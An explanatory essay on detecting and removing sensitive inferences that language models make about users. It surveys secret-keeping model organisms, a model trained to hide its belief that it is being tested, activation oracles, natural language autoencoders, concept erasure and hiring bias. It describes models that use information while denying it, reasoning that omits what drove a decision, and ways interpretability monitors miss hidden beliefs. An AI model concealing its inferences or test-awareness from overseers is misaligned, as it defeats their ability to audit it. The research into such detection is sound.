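Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. They used 500 first-person questions whose best answer depends on gender. In one, a user asks how much iron someone like them needs each day. The first copy learned to answer 18 mg for most women under 50, and the second learned to answer 8 mg.

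Another 225 examples taught the models to hide the user's gender. In 150 of them, the user asks what gender they are and the model replies that it can't tell. The other 75 stopped the models from confusing the user's gender with their own. The researchers also mixed in about ten times as many unrelated chats, because narrow training can leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of the paper, they trained without these chats, and tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on another of their models, which hid a secret word.

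To check that the models used the information, the researchers asked 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma scored near chance. The trained copies scored about as well as the original did when it was given the user's gender at the start of each question. Training on a few hundred examples was enough to make a model use information about a user while denying that it had that information.

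The auditor was a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, which had to guess the user's gender from one exchange. In the harder test, the exchange was a direct attempt to make the model reveal the gender. The researchers compared several kinds of extra information:

| What the auditor had besides the exchange | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% |
| Words that a middle layer's activations point towards (the *logit lens*) | 66.2% |
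| Descriptions of features active inside the model | 87.0% |
| A reply sampled with more randomness | 59.8% |
| Text the model wrote to complete a passage someone else had begun | 95.5% and 97.7% (two versions) |

The feature descriptions come from a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits activations into many separate features. They helped the auditor only when they came from the trained copies. On ordinary questions, those descriptions raised its score to 85.4%, while descriptions from the original model left it at 50.0%.

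The best text-only methods therefore beat every method that read the model's activations. One hypothesis is that the training to keep the secret applies mainly when the model is answering as an assistant. A reasoning penalty also targets one kind of text, so a penalized model might still name the user's religion when completing a sentence. But that would be weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than naming the gender was, because the gender prompts gave no clue to the answer and the model had to draw on its training. A meal-plan request includes the fasting hours, so the model could work out the religion while completing the sentence, even if it had ignored religion when writing the menu.

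Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker internal readings by noting that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it at that moment. An auditor checking whether a model has inferred a user's religion should therefore read its activations while it writes the menu, as well as when it declines to name the religion.

This experiment differs from sensitive inference in two major ways. First, neither copy inferred anyone's gender from a conversation. Each learned one fixed fact about all its users, so a copy that had learned its users are women would presumably give a man the iron dose for women. Second, Gemma 2 doesn't write a chain of thought before answering, so the training suppressed an admission in the answer but had no written reasoning to suppress.

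### A model that hides its belief about being tested

Whether a model thinks it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, as its guesses about users do. Developers usually measure this by counting how often the model mentions being tested, but the count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's safety documents on two Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only mentions would have suggested that recognition had declined.

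To make a model's belief visible in its answers, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models. According to the documents, these models add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. After this training, the model added the symbol, but it also discussed at length in its reasoning whether the prompt was a test.

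The researchers then had another model delete every mention of tests and of the symbol from the reasoning, changing as little else as possible. They trained their model to imitate the edited versions, and then to prefer them to the originals. They also made a second copy of each pair, in which the rejected version kept its unedited reasoning and also used the symbol incorrectly. To create these errors, they removed the symbol from answers to tests and added it to answers in ordinary chats.

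The preference step resembles a reasoning penalty because both discourage certain content in the reasoning. The edited examples also supply a replacement for that content. The researchers also rewarded correct use of the symbol, much as a grader might reward meal plans that suit the user's religion.

The table shows how often the original and trained models mentioned being tested, and how often the trained model added the symbol. The trained model had a system prompt identifying it as a member of the fictional family. A mention is a statement recognizing a test question in the two sets of test questions, and a statement of suspicion that someone is checking the model's behaviour in the other sets.

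| Prompts | Original mentions it | Trained model mentions it | Symbol | Symbol when told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 43.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Disguised harmful requests (SG-Bench) | 29.5% | 0.5% | 19.8% | 82.0% |
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 9.5% | 1.0% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

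On the knowledge questions, the model added the § symbol almost every time, and in roughly four out of five answers its reasoning never mentioned a test. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain when the symbol appeared, because when the researchers stated in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model added it to less than 1% of answers on every question set they tried this on.

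The results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. The model almost stopped mentioning its suspicion, and it rarely added the symbol either, though the last column shows that it still could. The training may have weakened the suspicion itself, or the symbol may have become tied mostly to the look of test questions. Across 3,176 prompts, the symbol tended to appear where the original model had recognized a test question (rank correlation 0.42) and was slightly less likely to appear where the original had suspected a check on its behaviour (−0.09). One round of training may therefore have hidden one belief and removed a related one, though the symbol alone can't confirm the removal.

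### Tools that looked for the belief

Donnelly and colleagues next tested whether tools could predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. They built every tool on the original model, so none had information about what the symbol meant. They evaluated each tool by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen response with the symbol higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gets 1.

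The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The best reading from the *Jacobian Lens*, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model likely to say later, reached 0.72. An activation oracle, described below, reached 0.63. These figures overstate how well the tools work, because each is the best of many variants. All three tools scored close to chance on one of the four sets. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so a good score there could come from the wording, as with the probes for user attributes.

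One probe direction was no better than chance at detection, with a median AUC of 0.49, but it worked well for steering. Adding it to the activations raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.2%. A developer who tested that direction only as a detector would have discarded it, despite its strong effect on the model's behaviour.

### Is a test like a user's religion?

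The comparison is fair in one important way. Without being taught to recognize tests, the original Qwen model inferred from cues in the prompt that it was being tested and wrote that down. Training then removed most of those statements. A penalty on "probably Ramadan" would also apply to an inference that the model already makes and states without being taught to. The gender models had no such conclusion to suppress.

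The experiment is a less fair comparison when it comes to the model's reason for keeping the belief. Recognizing a test doesn't help a model answer a general-knowledge question, so the researchers had to invent a symbol and train the model to use it. Recognizing that a user is observing Ramadan can improve a meal plan without that extra training, but this gives the model a reason to keep the belief only if the grader rewards tailoring. A plan without pork is also harder to interpret than the symbol, which has one likely meaning, because cost, taste or chance could explain the omission.

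Detection could be harder or easier for religion. Donnelly and colleagues consider their case easy because the cues are conspicuous and the symbol is a kind of admission, whereas a user's religion may show only in faint cues. But researchers can ask users about their religion and train a probe on the replies, while nobody can tell from outside whether a model took a given prompt for a test. The replies would still describe the users, not the model's guesses about them.

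### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary words. An auditor could give it activations from the meal-plan conversation and ask what religion the model infers the user has.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train the oracle from a copy of the model it will read. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the oracle's own activation $r$ at each placeholder changes to

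$$r' = r+\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h$ is an activation from the other model. Dividing by the length of $h$ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of $r$ gives it a size that the oracle can handle. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. It answers questions about hidden instructions, classifies texts and predicts the words before or after the activations.

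None of these examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracles still did better than earlier activation-reading methods on all three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues had built, including the gender models. The secret word was much harder to identify than the gender. The oracle got the word right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

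Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, examined that warning with four oracles and 20 secret words, using 6,000 questions per oracle. They left out the gender task because oracles almost always get it right, which gives too few errors to study. On the secret words:

| Method | Correct answers | Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
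|---|---|---|
| Free answer, with the oracle stating its confidence as a number | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The oracles' stated confidence levels were useless; the oracle for Gemma 2 gave 100% almost every time. Scoring the listed words worked far better, partly because free answers were often a generic word such as "secret". With that method, at least 90% of the more confident half of each oracle's answers were right.

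An auditor interested in religion can also list the possible answers. Each secret-word model had a secret, but a chatbot may not have guessed a user's religion, so the list would need a "no guess" option. Without one, the oracle would have to assign a religion to every user.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. They also point out that a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Muslim, the oracle could recover the words "before dawn" from the activations and make the inference itself.

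### An oracle's blind spot

An auditor might expect an oracle to read a secretive model better after training on that model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on different copies. The effect was clearest for models that gave hints about their word and had no ordinary chats in their training:

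| The oracle learned from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, which has no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle still had the information, but its training had changed what it reported. A probe on the oracle's own activations identified the word far more often than chance, and undoing the training in some middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the oracle's answers. All the oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss their word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

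A developer auditing a model after a reasoning penalty should therefore be wary of training a new oracle on it. If the activations always carry the same unstated conclusion, the oracle may learn to leave it out. An oracle trained before the penalty avoids this problem, though it may miss information that the penalty has moved. Using both would help, as would testing them on a model with a known secret. A new oracle might be less likely to leave out a user's religion, because that conclusion would vary between users, unlike a single hidden word.

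### Descriptions without questions

A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. One, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

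where AR is the reconstructor. To do well, the text has to carry much of the information in the activation. Before this training, the researchers have another model summarize passages of text. The verbalizer learns to write those summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This start helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished versions recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

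Descriptions of a model's activations have already exposed a false inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched to Russian, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still switched when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that its training data contained messages translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they found such data. This guess was obvious because it changed the language of the answer, but one that only removed pork from a menu would be much easier to overlook.

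Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar trait more systematically. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays by writers from nine native-language groups and asked it to identify each writer's native language, wording the question 32 ways. They also asked these questions with each essay replaced by descriptions of four to eight of the model's activations from it. For almost every wording, the model did better with the descriptions than with the essays. The same was true when it was asked to identify bloggers' age groups.

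This experiment is probably the closest of these to a sensitive inference, because the traits come from cues in real people's writing and nobody trained the model to hide them. It still doesn't show that the model concealed the traits, since the model may have been unable to use the information when asked. The verbalizer, itself a language model, could also have inferred the trait from details of the essay preserved in the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the essays alone, so the gap may shrink as models improve.

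The method can still work after a model is trained further, which matters for comparing a model before and after a penalty. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in tests on twelve models trained to hide a word, verbalizers made for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described how the activations of a model trained to keep a word secret differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word for most models. A developer could compare a penalized model with an unpenalized copy in the same way.

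### Fluent descriptions and true ones

A verbalizer's descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. A description might therefore be right that the user is fasting but wrong about the religion.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "Jewish" and "Muslim" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction is just as good as before, but anyone reading the descriptions gets the wrong religion.

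Denamganaï also measured how much readers can learn from the descriptions. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false accounts changed one or two details. A score of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from another conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B when given the descriptions, compared with 92–100% when given the conversation itself.

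An auditor can read the conversation for the details it contains, so the descriptions would be more valuable for questions the text doesn't settle, such as whether religion changed the menu. Denamganaï tested a comparable case by checking whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. If descriptions of the meal-plan activations left out religion, that would therefore be only weak evidence that religion had no effect on the menu.

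## Removing an attribute from a model's internal representations

A penalty on a model's reasoning is computed from text, so it doesn't act directly on the model's internal representations. To try to remove an attribute from those representations, a developer would have to edit the activations or train the model with a signal that depends on them. Researchers tried both on race and gender long before reasoning models existed. The early methods often hid an attribute from the measure that guided its removal, but other measures could still detect it. More recent edits have greatly reduced bias in hiring decisions, where race should make no difference. Removing information about a user's diabetes from a model that plans meals would be riskier, because the meals should depend on it.

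### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks on tweets. In each network, an *encoder* turned a tweet into a list of numbers, and another part used the list for a task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative. The researchers balanced the data so that knowing the writer's race, gender or age wouldn't help with the task. A separate classifier could still predict these attributes from the encoder's output.

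To remove them, the researchers used *adversarial training*. An adversary learns to predict the attribute $z$ from the encoder's output $h(x)$, while the encoder learns to do the task and make the adversary fail. The encoder and the task classifier $c$ minimize

$$L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-L\big(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)),z\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the task and $L$ measures prediction error.

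The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, which looks like complete removal. The researchers then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished encoder's output:

| Task and attribute | Accuracy without adversarial training | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
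| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The encoder had learned to defeat one adversary, but that didn't protect it from another. Using five adversaries at once lowered the first result from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network couldn't learn the task at all.

A prediction with 56% accuracy is weak evidence about any one writer, and such a weak trace of the attribute may not affect a network's decisions. But a developer who checked only the adversary would have reported no trace. A developer could make the same mistake by adding a probe's score to a chatbot's reward and then checking the result with that same probe.

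### Gender in word embeddings

*Word embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent words. Earlier researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its embedding pointed along the direction between "she" and "he", and developed ways to remove that component from the embeddings of words such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two of these methods in *Lipstick on a Pig*.

An algorithm sorted the debiased embeddings of the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two groups, without any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. The embedding of "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to those of "receptionist" and "caregiver". A nonlinear classifier trained on the debiased embeddings of 1,000 words predicted the original bias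 of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy for the first method and 97% for the second.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hid the bias. Similarly, a model might lose the direction that separates Muslim users from others and still show a proxy effect.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed an edit with a mathematical guarantee. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the attribute. They prove that the best linear probe is one that ignores the activations exactly when every group has the same average activations, which is equivalent to zero covariance:

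$$\mathbb E[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb E[X]\ \text{for every group } i\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0$$

"Best" here means lowest average error under any convex measure, which includes the usual ones for training probes. The edit that achieves this is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb E[X])$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activations removes that part. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction, and no other edit of this type gives the same guarantee while changing the activations less on average.

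A nonlinear classifier may still detect the attribute. Suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1 for Muslim users, and have opposite signs for everyone else, with each combination equally common within its group. Each activation then averages zero in both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing. But multiplying the two activations gives 1 for every Muslim user and −1 for everyone else. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they could do a similar calculation.

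In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by applying the edit to embeddings of face photographs from four image models. On new photographs, a linear classifier could barely detect the erased attributes, with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. That network was trained specifically to find the attributes, so a chatbot's later layers might recover less.

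Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. They find that erasing more of the attribute lowers task performance, though less so with more capable language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee for representations that are independent of the attribute but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original representation. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that protecting against every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

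Even when erasure reduces bias, later training can bring some of it back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from an older language model's embeddings of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. They also warn that a model trained with erasure in place might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

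### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related edit to chatbots that screened job applicants. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or gender. When the prompt was simple and included an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias.

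Adding realistic details brought the bias back. When the prompt included the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and similar gaps favoured women. Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the strongest candidates.

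The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the candidate's identity changed the decision. This happened with 63 résumés in one test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. One résumé described a career in military IT. Claude accepted it from "Tamika Williams", describing the skills as transferable, and rejected it from "Todd Baker", partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. As with the loan decisions, chance could explain some of these changes but not the overall gap.

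The researchers then edited four open models. For race and for gender, they found the direction $u_d$ that separated the two groups' average activations, using invented scenarios instead of the résumés. At every layer and token, they changed the activations $v$ to

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

where $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is how far $v$ points along the direction and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate therefore gets the same neutral value. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1.

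The cost to general ability was small for most of the models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU:

| Model | Change in MMLU score | Change in share of candidates accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | −6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.7 | +13.5 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. The largest gap they found between groups under any single instruction was about 15 points. If two equally large groups moved to a rate between their original ones, the average would change by at most half that gap, or about 7.5 points. The edit probably also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient.

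In an experiment that comes close to testing a sensitive inference, the researchers replaced candidates' names with membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although its directions came from scenarios that used names and pronouns instead of colleges. So the college probably affected decisions partly through a representation of race, which fits concealment better than a proxy effect. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but those are less likely to share a direction with names.

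### Hiring tests on newer models

Newer models appear less biased in simple tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The rest showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.0 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. But the prompts didn't include careers-page text or an instruction to be selective, which had brought bias back in 2025 tests. The study also didn't test editing the models' internal representations.

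The direction of bias can also vary. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in job advertisements led some open models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalize them.

Removing a cue from the input works when it is the only important one. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), telling five models to ignore gender didn't reduce their preference for women in a Japanese setting, but removing the names nearly eliminated it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still infer ethnic background from the prose of résumés without names. This had no detectable effect on screening, and any common difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. The models may not have used what they could infer, but most of them shortlisted everyone,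 so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

### Erasing something the answer needs

A hiring model doesn't need to use anyone's race, but a meal planner may need to account for a user's diabetes. The edit from the hiring study would make the model represent every user as halfway between having diabetes and not having it. Someone fasting while taking insulin might then get a weaker warning about low blood sugar, or none. The model might still respond correctly to the word "insulin" in the request, but a user whose messages contain only indirect cues would have less protection.

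He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general for linear erasure. Let $W$ be whether a user needs a warning and $Z$ whether they have diabetes. Suppose that 60% of users with diabetes need the warning and 10% of other users do, and call the difference $\beta=0.5$. If a score $s$ reveals nothing about diabetes beyond the need for a warning, then on average

$$\mathbb E[s\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[s\mid Z=0]=\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[s\mid W=1]-\mathbb E[s\mid W=0]\big)$$

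Linear erasure makes the left side zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, the term in brackets must be, so the score can't separate users who need the warning from those who don't. A linear score can stay useful only by treating users with the same need differently depending on whether they have diabetes. In the simplest case, it gives lower scores to the users with diabetes, which is dangerous because they may miss a warning they need.

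They found this pattern in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives AUCs for one medical image model:

| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
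| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After ordinary erasure, the linear classifier was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube than in those without one. The neural network lost little accuracy. A chatbot is also nonlinear, so erasing diabetes from its representations might harm its advice less than the proof suggests, but the erasure might also remove less of the attribute.

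The last column shows a compromise that equalizes the average activations only among patients with the same diagnosis. It keeps whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube and tries to remove the rest. This avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and left the tube about as hard to detect. But the developer has to choose the task in advance, and a chatbot's users ask for help with many different tasks.

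Erasure also usually needs examples labelled with the attribute, and developers may not want to collect users' religions or diagnoses. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023) developed a method that can work from the proportion of people in each group instead, described in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*. They warn that the method can seriously damage performance when the attribute is hard to distinguish from the task.

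### Training for equal answers

A developer could instead leave the representation alone and train the model to give equal answers where the attribute is irrelevant. This aims at disuse. The penalty on use suggested by the gender-stereotype experiment could serve here with one added factor, $k(x)$:

$$R(x,a)=Q(a)-\lambda\,k(x)\,U(x,x')$$

As before, $U$ is 1 if the answer depends on the cue and 0 if it does not. The new factor, $k$, is 1 if the attribute is irrelevant to the request and 0 if it matters. For advice about negotiating a salary, $k$ would be 1 for both religion and diabetes. For the meal plan, $k$ would be 0 for diabetes, so the model could still warn about low blood sugar.

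Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, pursue a similar goal without training. Their method runs the prompt twice, once with sensitive words replaced by a neutral token, and blends the model's scores for each possible next token:

$$\hat z=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

The method then generally allows only tokens that are plausible under both the blended and the masked scores. Across six models, standard measures of bias fell by 30–55%, with no clear loss of reasoning accuracy. But the method has to locate the sensitive words. In the meal plan, the meal hours are the cue to religion, and masking them would delete part of the request.

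Training could use the request that mentions the meal-timing study as the version without the cue, but someone would still have to decide when an attribute matters. For example, it is hard to decide whether to leave out pork, because doing so helps a fasting Muslim but may puzzle a Bahá'í user.

A model that gives equal answers in training may not do so elsewhere. The hiring models passed simple tests but became biased when the prompts were more realistic, so training pairs would need to include both kinds of prompt. The attribute also remains available inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that open models made equal mortgage decisions for Black- and White-sounding names but still represented the difference internally, and that fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer could make a model consistently biased.

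Whether to erase an attribute or train for equal answers depends on what the model is for. A program that only screens résumés has no legitimate use for race, so erasing it does little harm if the developer checks general ability and acceptance rates afterwards. A general chatbot may advise the same person on both salary and insulin. Training for equal answers suits it better because it can allow diabetes to affect the insulin advice but not the salary advice.

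## What users and the law object to

Erasing an attribute or training for equal answers is worthwhile only if the inference, or its use, does harm. If only the written words do harm, a reasoning penalty that keeps them out of the log is enough. People object to different things about sensitive inferences, so they can disagree about whether a model that doesn't state them is a success.

### The words, the inference and its use

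The objection to writing down sensitive inferences is that someone may read them. Private details in a model's reasoning do leak, and an employee, a hacker or a relative who shares the account may mistake a wrong guess for a fact. If this is the only problem, hiding the inferences is as good as removing them.

Other people object to the inference itself. A user who asks for meals before dawn and after sunset has chosen to reveal their meal times, not their religion. A system that infers the religion overrides that choice, even if nobody reads the result. The harm is harder to identify when the system makes a guess during one reply and doesn't keep it.

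The objection to use is clearest in employment. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, describes a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices one visiting a health clinic at lunchtime. The company infers an illness and could consider it when deciding on promotions. An employee passed over for this reason loses the promotion whether or not anyone writes down the diagnosis. For someone who objects to use, concealment is probably the worst outcome, because the inference still affects the decision and the employee has no evidence of it. Leaving the inference unused would satisfy this person, but not someone who objects to the inference itself.

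### What 18 ChatGPT users thought

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their software extracted facts from each person's messages, drew inferences from those facts and scored each inference for sensitivity. Participants chose one inference from each of six categories, such as goals and relationships, and the software added the most sensitive one they had not chosen in each category. This produced 215 inferences, 12 for each participant except one, who had 11.

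Participants were more curious than distressed. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Average comfort was 3.17 for the 12 inferences they found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for the 23 they found both intrusive and surprising. One participant reacted to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected the system to be able to make that inference, though she didn't think it was wrong.

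Some participants objected to the inference itself. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but said 23 of these weren't useful for the system to know. More of the inferences that made them uncomfortable were inaccurate (22) than accurate (15).

The largest differences depended on who would use the inference:

| Who would use it, and why | Comfort, all inferences | About relationships | About interests |
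|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each recipient came with a different purpose, so the ratings can't show whether the recipient or the purpose mattered. In the interviews, some participants worried that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. One said that visible recommendations felt less intrusive than a chatbot changing how it talks to you. This is a complaint about silent use, but it comes from only one person.

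A sample of 18 can show what kinds of objection users have, but not how common they are. Even if the participants had been chosen at random, 14 out of 18 would be consistent with anywhere from about 52% to 94% of users. The researchers instead recruited through their institution, social media and personal contacts, and the group was young and familiar with AI. The difference between platforms and advertisers is more reliable because the same people rated both.

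Small samples can also miss rare reactions. If one user in 20 would find an inference frightening, a random group of 18 would include nobody like that about 40% of the time. This matters for inferences about sexual orientation, because exposure could be dangerous for a few people even if it is trivial for most.

### Whether people see an inference coming

*Beyond PII* tested whether people can anticipate what a model will infer. The researchers gave 240 adults in the United States four short invented comments each. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment, such as the writer's location or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight.

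On average, participants recognized the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). The 40% baseline assumes that a guesser picks the neutral option a fifth of the time. A guesser who never picked it would get 50%, slightly more than the participants, but the participants were better at ruling out wrong attributes. On a score that weights both skills equally, they averaged 0.58, compared with 0.50 for that guesser.

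With 240 people making four judgments each, the 48% is uncertain by only about three points, which is precise enough to show that people did badly on this task. The study didn't test how well they predict inferences from their own chats, and none of the eight attributes was health, religion or orientation. After learning what a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% weren't concerned about any.

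Users who can't anticipate an inference can't avoid it by writing more carefully, and they can't object to one that the model never mentions.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing" religious beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent.

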